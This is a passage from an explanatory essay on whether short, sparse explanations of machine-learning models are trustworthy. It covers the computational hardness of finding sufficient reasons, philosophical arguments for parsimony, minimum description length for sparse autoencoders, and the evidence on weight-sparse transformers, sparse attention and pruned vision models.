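| Check that a set is sufficient | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
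| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Count the variants that get a "yes" | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete task, one can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete task, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a quick way to confirm a "yes". Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network combines both difficulties, since one has to search through the possible sets and rule out every counterexample to each. This task belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than the previous two.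 The last row concerns counting, which they believe is harder still.

The lender's model shows why linear models are easy. Fixing the input with the largest difference lowers the best case from 2.8 to 0.4, and fixing the next largest lowers it to −0.5. No other order gets below zero with fewer inputs. In a decision tree, the applicant's path is already a sufficient reason, but a shorter reason may combine conditions from several branches.

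Counting is hard even for linear models, because the number of combinations doubles with each input. In a large linear model, an exact shortest reason is therefore easier to find than an anchor's exact precision, although random sampling can estimate the precision well. These results all describe worst cases, so they don't rule out methods that work quickly on most of the models people use.

### Guarantees for neural networks

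For networks, researchers usually start with every input fixed and release them one at a time, fixing an input again if releasing it means the decision is no longer guaranteed. This takes one difficult check per input, and the resulting explanation depends on the order in which the inputs are tried. For the refused applicant, releasing the debt, the late payment, the income and the job tenure first brings the best case to exactly 0, which is still a refusal, but nothing else can then be released. The explanation is then her missing credit history, her savings and the two inputs on which she is perfectly typical. If the researcher reverses the order but leaves credit history until last, the explanation is credit history and debt. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

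Releasing several inputs at once would be faster, but checking each one separately doesn't show that they can be released together. If the applicant's credit history, debt and late payment are fixed, the lender can release either the debt or the late payment and refusal is still certain. If it releases both, she might be approved. To check a group of inputs together, FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, computes an upper limit on their joint effect. The limit is cautious, so the explanation is certain to be sufficient but may be longer than necessary. They report that FAME runs faster and gives shorter explanations than the best earlier method. They also report the first explanations of this cautious kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs.

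Another approach, from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), merges neurons that behave alike and runs the checks on the resulting smaller network. The merging method guarantees that any set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

These guarantees usually hold only near the original input, for example as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The narrower this range, the shorter the explanation can be. If none of the refused applicant's contributions could rise by more than 0.2, her score could not exceed −0.4, and an empty list would be a sufficient reason for refusing her. A short explanation may therefore mean that few inputs matter, or only that the researcher allowed very small changes.

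An exact explanation can also be far too long. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks whose neurons output zero when their total input is negative. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and acts as a simple linear model within each one. To explain a decision, they list the inequalities that define the input's region and the part of it where the decision stays the same, then remove every inequality that follows from the others. The resulting list is exact and has no redundant inequalities, but it tends to grow with the number of neurons, and each inequality can involve every input. Woods and colleagues call the results "arguably not very satisfying" and suggest making the network's weights sparse. They have not yet tested the explanations with users.

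### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Short sufficient explanations of image classifiers can be meaningless to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that kept a classifier confident with the rest of the picture masked. Networks trained on a standard set of small photographs stayed confident with 95% of the pixels masked, and people could not recognise anything in the remaining pixels. In larger photographs, pixels near the border could be enough, even though the object is usually in the middle.

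The explanation may be at fault. A picture that is 95% blank is unlike anything in the training data, and the network has to give some answer. The test also uses only one mask, so it does not show that the visible pixels would settle the decision whatever the rest of the picture contained. A picture has an enormous number of subsets of pixels, so a search for the smallest one that works may well find an oddity. Even if those pixels are enough, the network may rely on much more when it is given the whole picture, just as the late payment was enough to complete the case against the loan applicant but her debt counted too.

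Carter and colleagues blame the model and its data. They trained new networks on only such pixels, and these networks did well on test pictures reduced in the same way. So the pixels carry statistical information about the class, at least within that collection of photographs. This is strong evidence against the view that the subsets are only a product of the masking, though it doesn't show how much the original networks depended on them. If the model is at fault, a more natural-looking explanation would only hide the problem. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly hiding pixels during training, reduced the problem.

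Explanations that use concepts instead of pixels still have this difficulty. Canizales and colleagues found that "fairy" and "coal" were each sufficient for one classifier to label satellite pictures as annual crops. They regard such cases as signs of spurious reasoning in the model, but their own methods may also contribute. One of their three erasure methods often changed the predictions of the network VGG19 before they had erased anything, so they did not use that method for VGG19. VGG19 also had the most explanations with irrelevant concepts, which they suspect came from how they translated its activations into concepts.

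Sun and colleagues compared SEV with DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, on the tabular COMPAS data. For one man whom the model expected to reoffend, DiCE reported that the prediction would change if his number of juvenile crimes rose from one to five. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and attribute it to the search, which can land on outliers. The statement is useless as advice to the man, but it is true of the model, which rates him as a lower risk with four more crimes on his record. A developer would want to know about this defect, and could miss it by relying on SEV, which avoids such statements by comparing people only with typical values.

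## The argument from simplicity: shorter explanations are more likely to be true

A sufficient reason can be short because the other facts make no difference, and anyone with access to the model can check this. Supporters of the argument from simplicity make the bolder claim that if two explanations fit everything known about a model, the shorter one is more likely to be true.

One can prefer simple explanations without believing that they are more likely to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* explains, it may be rational to believe the simpler of two theories, or only to work with it, and these two claims need different justifications. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) outlines the view of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who counted simplicity among the virtues that make a theory useful but give no reason to think it true.

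Someone who gives a short explanation may be taking no position on what it omits, or may be denying it. Suppose A is "the model counted her missing credit history" and B is "the model counted her debt". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the advice to assert only A, and take no position on B, a "razor of silence". A is always at least as probable as A and B together, but this follows from logic alone and isn't evidence about models. A "razor of denial" is the advice to prefer "A and not B" to "A and B", which requires some reason to think that B is false. Researchers who claim that eleven neurons carry out a behaviour are usually also denying that the other neurons are necessary.

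### Swinburne's rival laws

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the strong claim that the simplest theory is the most likely to be true, but only among theories that have equal scope, predict the data equally well and fit equally well with background knowledge. *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes his thesis.

Swinburne (2005), in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, argues that science would be impossible without this principle. He imagines a rival to Newton's law of gravity with an extra term that is zero until the galaxies are as far apart as they will be tomorrow. Both laws fit every observation so far but make different predictions for tomorrow, so the only reason to prefer Newton's is that it is simpler. Swinburne defines simplicity as having few entities, few kinds of entity and few laws, each relating few variables in a mathematically simple way.

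Different explanations of a model can also fit the same observations. If a model has refused every applicant without a credit history that a researcher has seen, it might refuse all such applicants, or all except those with savings above $3 million. She can test this by entering a made-up applicant with that much savings instead of waiting for a real one. Simplicity matters only for the inputs she hasn't tried, but for a large model those are nearly all the possible inputs.

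Swinburne also says that the probability of a hypothesis of narrow scope, such as one about the mass of a single planet, depends mostly on background evidence. A claim about one model is also narrow, so his account implies that knowledge of how similar models behave should usually count for more than a direct appeal to simplicity.

### The price of an extra cause

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, express the argument in terms of Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of an explanation E:

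log P(E | data) = log P(data | E) + log P(E) + a constant

The first term on the right measures how well E predicts the data. Simplicity belongs in the second term, the prior probability of E.

Suppose each neuron in a network has a 1% chance of taking part in some behaviour, independently of the others. Adding a neuron to the explanation then multiplies its prior probability by 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The longer explanation is more probable overall only if it makes the experimental results more than 99 times as likely. If the chance were 50%, an extra neuron would leave the prior unchanged, and if it were 90%, each extra neuron would make the explanation nine times as probable a priori. Bayes' rule therefore favours short explanations only if causes are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober similarly holds that every appeal to parsimony in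 science depends on assumptions about its particular subject.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave each law a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k grows with the complexity of the law's equation. Karl Popper objected that giving simpler laws higher probabilities contradicts the axioms of probability. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". One reply is to compare straight lines only with parabolas whose squared term has a nonzero coefficient.

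The same problem arises for sparse models, because a linear model with three non-zero weights is a special case of a model with eight weights. Someone who prefers the sparse model must think the other five weights have a good chance of being exactly zero. That is reasonable if the developer used a method that produces zeros, such as the lasso, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

### There are few short hypotheses

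Learning theory offers a defence of simplicity that doesn't assume causes are rare. Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that if a fast method can always find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations, then it is possible to quickly learn a rule that will probably be approximately correct on new cases.

There are few short rules, so one that fits the data is less likely to do so by chance. Ten bits can encode at most 1,024 rules. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has a chance of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, of fitting 100 random cases. The chance that any bad rule among the 1,024 fits all 100 is below 3%. Thirty bits can encode more than a billion rules, which is too many for the same calculation to give a useful bound.

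However, the guarantee would be just as strong for 1,024 very long rules, provided the researcher listed them before seeing the data, so brevity helps only by keeping the list small. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* warns that readers could easily take these results as a justification of Occam's razor, although they concern a constrained setting with noiseless, independent samples.

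Those conditions are easier to meet with a model than with nature, because the researcher can draw inputs at random and record the exact outputs. But the theorem covers only how well a rule predicts the model's outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call behavioural faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It doesn't cover what they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the model's internal steps.

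### The bet on sparsity

Statisticians have a more practical argument, called the bet on sparsity. Suppose there are 1,000 possible causes and only 100 observations. If five causes matter, a method such as the lasso has a good chance of finding them. If all 1,000 matter about equally, no method can estimate them from so little data. Statisticians may as well assume that few causes matter, because they would fail anyway if the assumption were false. This is a reason to look for sparse answers, but it isn't evidence that the truth is sparse.

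Assuming sparsity makes sense only when data are scarce. Nine well-chosen queries would completely reveal the lender's linear model, including all eight weights, so there is no need to assume it is sparse. In a large network, the possible combinations of neurons far outnumber the experiments anyone could run, so assuming sparsity is a sensible way to search for an explanation.

People who design experiments rely on a related rule of thumb, the sparsity-of-effects principle, which is that single factors and pairs of factors usually dominate an outcome, while interactions among three or more rarely matter. Eight factors with two settings each have 255 possible effects, and the principle lets the experimenter ignore all but the 36 that involve one or two factors. The principle can fail near an optimum, where small changes to any single factor have almost no effect.

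Whether neural networks obey the principle is an empirical question. Koriche and colleagues could not remove all the error on the Nomao data by adding features to their linear formula. The remaining error probably came from interactions between features, since the features were all yes-or-no.

### Counting bits

Minimum description length puts simplicity and accuracy on the same scale. The best explanation E of some data D is the one that minimises

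L(E) + L(D | E)

where L(E) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation and L(D | E) is the number needed to write down what it leaves unexplained. Suppose a lender made 1,000 decisions. A 10-bit rule gets 20 of them wrong, and identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, so the total is 210 bits. A more detailed rule takes 60 bits but has only five exceptions, for a total of 110. The longer rule is the better explanation.

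Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. To describe one set of activations, one must state which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

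where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is now the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify. With B = 7, the sparser of these two codes is the longer one:

| Active latents | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 × (7 + 10) = 170 |
| 8 | 1,048,576 | 8 × (7 + 20) = 216 |

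The larger dictionary would give a shorter code only if it used six or fewer active latents. This count also leaves out the dictionary itself, which only needs to be sent once.

For the language model GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the activations directly. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one latent would ever be active. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits for this dictionary (they report 13,993, apparently by mistake), still more than the autoencoder needs. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder loses some information and the other two methods do not.

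Description length can also show when a dictionary has divided a concept too finely. Suppose half of all texts are in French and half are about law, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent for each has an average of one active latent per text (its L0) and needs 2 bits per text. A second dictionary has three latents, for French law, other French texts and other legal texts. At most one of these is ever active, so L0 falls to 0.75, but the description length rises to 2.43 bits. If 45% of all texts were both French and legal, the three latents would need only 1.57 bits, while the original two would still need 2, so the extra latent would be worth having. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so someone who minimises L0 would split the concepts either way.

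Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. The densest ones learned small fragments, and the sparsest learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, though the researchers judged the features by eye, and digits really are made of strokes. Their method also departs from the full formula by setting a limit on the error instead of counting it in bits.

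Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, place this work in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. They distinguish parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its length in bits), and complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it). L0 measures parsimony. They point out that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a count treats a very complicated entity the same as a simple one. They say description length solves several problems for sparse autoencoders (Ayonrinde worked on both papers), but they still consider it an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

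### From nature to a trained model

These arguments were developed for theories about nature and may not carry over to models such as neural networks, so one has to check whether they still apply. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science and found that none extended naturally to two well-known disputes in philosophy.

Swinburne's principle applies only to theories that predict equally well. A researcher who studies a network already has its weights, which predict every output, and a circuit that preserves 95% of a behaviour predicts less accurately than they do. The principle therefore gives no reason to believe the circuit over the weights.

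Scientists prefer models with few parameters partly because a complex model can fit measurement noise and then predict badly. This reason mostly doesn't apply to explanations of a network, because its activations contain no measurement error. An explanation can still overfit a small set of prompts, but researchers can usually test it on more.

We can still be uncertain about which higher-level procedure a network carries out, because this isn't apparent from its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare internal features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit and then discover. In one case, two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Simplicity could be a reason to favour one of them if training tends to produce simple mechanisms.

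Training might favour simple models, but the kind of simplicity matters. A penalty that shrinks weights can leave almost all of them non-zero, as it did in the linear models of Sun and colleagues. A tendency towards smooth functions or small weights is therefore no reason to expect few active parts.

The data might also have few underlying causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data inherit structure from the world, and that a model generalises to the extent that it learns this structure. They concede that models may also memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A network that has memorised random labels has found no structure, so a short explanation of its answers would probably be wrong.

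Even when the data have few causes, the model may use many inputs. Suppose financial trouble is the only cause of default, and it shows up imperfectly in debt, late payments, savings and five other records. A model that combines all eight will usually predict better than one that relies on a single record, because the errors in the records partly cancel. We would then have reason to expect the model to have a single internal feature for financial trouble, but to compute it from many inputs.

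### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

The number of factors in an explanation depends on the words available. The lender's rule has eight terms when it is written using the inputs. Defining "shortfall" as the weighted sum of all eight reduces the rule to one term without changing the model or its decisions: the lender refuses anyone whose shortfall is too large.

Inside a network, sparsity also depends on the vocabulary, which here is the set of directions used to describe the activations. Two neurons with activations of 3 and 4 have an L0 of 2. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the direction at right angles to it, the same activations are 5 and 0, so the L0 is 1. Choosing directions this way can make any single set of activations look sparse, so sparsity is informative only if one vocabulary gives sparse descriptions of many inputs.

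The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary available. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" is a well-known example from philosophy. It applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", but it implies that emeralds not examined before that date are blue. The definition of "grue" looks contrived in English, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally contrived definition of "green".

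One reply from information theory is to measure an explanation's length by the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language then changes the length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This amount is negligible for very long descriptions, but a 1,000-bit translator could easily reverse the ranking of two explanations of about 200 bits.

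Another reply is to include the definitions of words when measuring an explanation's length. At 7 bits per weight, defining "shortfall" takes 56 bits, which is too many to be worthwhile for one letter. Spread over 1,000 letters, the definition adds less than a tenth of a bit to each. This seems right for a code, where a frequently used word is worth defining, but the applicant still wouldn't know what her shortfall consisted of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about a compressed file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each latent separately, which minimizing description length alone doesn't guarantee.

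A researcher can also choose the vocabulary by experiment instead of taste, keeping only the directions that change the network's behavior when altered. Many current dictionaries don't meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some latents help to reconstruct the activations but may have little effect on the model's output, so a researcher could add or remove them almost freely.

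## The argument from design: build models that are sparse from the start

The methods described so far shorten the explanation of an existing model. Supporters of the argument from design would instead build a model with only a few parts, so that its developer can explain it by stating all of them.

Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the work on choosing better references for credit decisions, is a leading advocate of building models that are sparse from the start. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that an explanation added after training must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of credit applicants, an applicant can't tell whether it is right for her.

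This objection applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A sufficient reason for a single refusal can be exact, because it doesn't have to account for other decisions. But finding one can be very hard in a large network, and the result can be too long to read. Rudin's proposal avoids both problems wherever a small model is accurate enough.

### Scoring systems and rule lists

A scoring system is a model that gives each factor a small whole number of points. Suppose the lender replaces its linear model with this one, and refuses anyone who has 4 points or more:

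| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| No credit history | 3 |
| High debt | 1 |
| A late payment | 1 |

The refused applicant has 5 points. The lender can print the whole model in her letter, so she can see that a missing credit history leads to refusal when combined with either of the other factors. However, this new model may make different decisions from the old one. If she paid off her debt and cleared the late payment, she would have 3 points and get the loan, but the old model would still refuse her, with a score of −0.7.

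To build a scoring system, a developer can search for the points that minimise

share of wrong predictions + C × number of factors with non-zero points

If C, the penalty for each factor, is 0.01, the search includes a factor only if it corrects at least 1% of the predictions. For a sparse decision tree, the penalty applies to each leaf instead. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model would be quicker but can make the model much less accurate, so Rudin and her collaborators search over whole numbers directly. This search can take a long time when there are many factors.

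One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reported that on data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred factors. Anyone reading the list can see that it uses age and sex, and can object to that.

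### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because many different models usually predict almost equally well on the same data. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model.

In the earlier example, eight records all reflect financial trouble. Suppose their errors are equally large and independent. Then the 56 possible models that use three of the eight records are equally accurate. If three records predict nearly as well as eight, the lender can use any of these sparse models. With other data, though, a large set of good models could consist entirely of complicated ones.

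The same abundance is a problem for applicants. Two lenders could choose different sets of three records, and an applicant might get a loan from one and not the other. Both could give her exact reasons, though neither would have evidence that its model was better. Barocas and colleagues objected that lenders choose which reasons to report. With a sparse model, the lender makes a similar choice earlier, when it selects the model.

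Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy is strongest for tables in which each column means something by itself. A pixel means almost nothing alone, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Nobody knows how to write a scoring system that completes computer code as well as a language model does. For such tasks, a developer who wants a sparse model has to make a neural network sparse.

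### Training a transformer with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built sparse versions of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They start training with all the weights available. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They gradually lower that fraction, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Training still computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, so a connection can return if it becomes useful.

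The aim is to leave each neuron with only a few connections, so that the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues also force about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

The model keeps one dense component, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token, so the sparse part doesn't need to memorise which tokens often follow each other. Each entry is easy to interpret, but a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens produces more than four million entries. The complete model is therefore far too large to read, unlike a scoring system, and researchers still have to isolate the part responsible for each behaviour.

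### Circuits for twenty coding tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the next token should be ".add" if a variable was defined as a set and "+=" if it was defined as a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on-off switch to each node, which is either a neuron or a channel that carries information through the network. They train the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the task loss low. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. Circuit size is the number of edges, or non-zero weights, between the remaining nodes.

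For the same target, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at either type of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
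2. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single mark.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues think that with so few edges, someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They doubt this is possible for the bracket-counting circuit, whose described channels have 283 edges and whose omitted parts have 1,217 more.

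These are favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks for close study because the tasks' circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things.

The researchers used the bracket circuit to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, because length dilutes the average that the circuit relies on. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 if the text is 10 tokens long, but only 0.05 if it is 40 tokens long. A flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so no fixed threshold can work for every length. The prediction held even with all the model's nodes on, and dense models of similar capability failed in the same way. Predicting an error from the circuit is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task. Successful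 pruning alone proves less, since *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) presents evidence that pruning can "find" circuits that were not really in the model.

### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Rudin's claim that simplicity requires little sacrifice doesn't hold for these networks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability.

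Part of the reason is that chips for machine learning are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but conclude that this kind of sparse model can never be as efficient as a dense one and is unlikely to reach the capability of the best models.

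For a model of fixed total size, keeping fewer non-zero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, because training has more possible connections to choose from. But so far the researchers have found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They therefore tried using a small sparse model as a guide to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training penalised inaccurate translations, as well as poor predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

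To test the bridges, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they moved one channel towards the value it has for single marks, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line. The effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

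Both tests used the same four-layer dense model. They suggest that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, although the dense model may still compute its answer in a more complicated way. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models only on narrow subjects, such as deception or refusal, to save computing power.

### Describing single weights

A weight in a circuit for closing strings can do something different elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that recognises such places. For one weight, the program checked whether the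 current token was "import" or "from".

They scored each program by putting the weight back in only some places in the text. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 10 units. Putting it back only in the places the program marks as mattering leaves a rise of 1 unit, which recovers 90% of the effect. Putting it back only in the other places leaves a rise of 8 units, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A program passes if it scores at least 75% and marks no more than half of the text.

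The strictest version of the test requires a good average score on ten new samples of text and a clear margin above chance. These are the shares of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Sparse or dense | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a general language model | Dense | 0.4% |

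Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a higher range in their summary, 12 to 31%. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one had more than six times the other's share of describable weights. The absolute numbers are less certain, since using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the less strict pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order.

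Most weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have had too little effect to describe, and others may need a richer vocabulary. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the program could check only the current token, and +0.83 when it could also check the eight tokens before it. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does then.

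Describing weights separately can reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers. Some of its nine input weights matter for single-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits. The label "detects numbers" is true, but a full explanation of the neuron would need several descriptions.

### Sparse attention

Developers can also make the links between tokens sparse while leaving the weights dense. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny share of influence. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate to each link that is either open or shut. Starting from an existing model, they continue training to solve this problem:

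minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest acceptable prediction loss. The procedure puts more weight on accuracy when the loss goes above τ, and more weight on shutting gates when the loss falls below it.

The method left 0.22% of attention links active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, so it kept fewer than ten links per attention head on average. They describe performance as unchanged, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo. The increase in OLMo means the model typically gives the right token about 5% less probability, for example 19% instead of 20%. This drop in performance is much smaller than the drop from training a weight-sparse model.

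The researchers then looked for the smallest set of components that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. In the sparse versions, these circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The drop in heads is more informative, since a method that shuts off links will naturally leave fewer edges. The computation within each token position remains dense.

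In tests on three text-classification datasets, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that sparse attention did not better show which words a model had relied on, a further benefit researchers had once hoped for. By the time a network applies attention, the representation at each position already contains information from many words. On a scale where 0 means that one input has all the influence on a representation and 1 means that all inputs have an equal share, models with sparse attention averaged between 0.46 and 0.91. Making attention sparser also weakened the match between attention and the measured importance of each word.

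The two results are compatible because one is about input words and the other is about model components. A circuit can have few attention heads and still use every word, as the bracket-counting circuit does.

### Sparse vision models without clearer explanations

The strongest evidence against the argument from design comes from image classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights from a vision transformer already trained on photographs. The method multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its usual input and removes the weights with the lowest products. After some further training, the pruned model's accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 83.7% for the original.

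In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the sparse model's circuits for recognising single classes had about 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's, but at least as many nodes. Individual neurons were no more selective, sparse autoencoder latents were no easier to interpret, and attributions were no more faithful.

The reduction in edges is also weak evidence that the computation became simpler, because removing 70% of weights at random would cut the edges among any fixed set of nodes by a factor of about 3.3. Zhang reached a similar conclusion in a later revision. The average circuit used 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.8% in the pruned one, and pruned circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

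The revision also shows that a sparse model can easily appear more explainable than it is. One test of an attribution map deletes the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls, with a faster fall counting as a better result. Pruned models did better on this test, but their confidence also fell faster when the pixels were deleted in random order, because the models were more fragile. Further training without pruning changed most measures at least as much as removing 70% of the weights did.

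A smaller experiment had mixed results. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned an image classifier in stages, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values and retraining each time. Removing 10 to 30% of the weights made the attribution maps focus more clearly on the object. At 50% and above, background noise began to return. At 70%, most of the concepts they extracted for the class "parachute" were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely changed. They judged the concepts by eye and only for that class.

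### Why the results might differ

Zhang suggests that sparse training lets a network organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that developed when all of them were available. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits and Zhang did not. It also fits the sparse attention results of Draye and colleagues, who also started from dense models but used training that continually rewarded the model for using fewer links. The important factor may therefore be whether the network can reorganise itself under pressure to be sparse, even if that pressure comes late.

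The experiments also differ in sparsity and task difficulty, which could also matter. The language models kept as few as one weight in 1,000, while the main pruned vision model kept 300 in 1,000. Choosing between two quotation marks is much easier than recognising an alligator in a photograph, which may need many nodes however a network is trained.

The choice of measurement also accounts for some of the difference. Gao and colleagues count edges, which may overstate how much simpler their circuits are, though a circuit with 12 nodes is small by either count. The search method can also have a large effect on circuit size. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a search method that, in vision transformers, found circuits with about a tenth as many edges as the best earlier method found, at similar accuracy. Gao and colleagues used one search method for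 both their sparse and dense models and tuned it for each, which makes their comparison fairer, but a better search might still narrow the gap.

Zhang proposes a direct test: training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. If its circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's, the way the network became sparse would be the likely explanation. If they didn't, the small circuits in the Python models might be due more to the simplicity of the tasks.

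## The argument from the network: trained models already compute with few active parts

Supporters of the argument from the network believe that ordinary training already produces networks that use only a few parts at a time, so developers would not have to force weights to zero. In their view, a sparse explanation is short because it describes how the network works, not because the reader has a limited memory.

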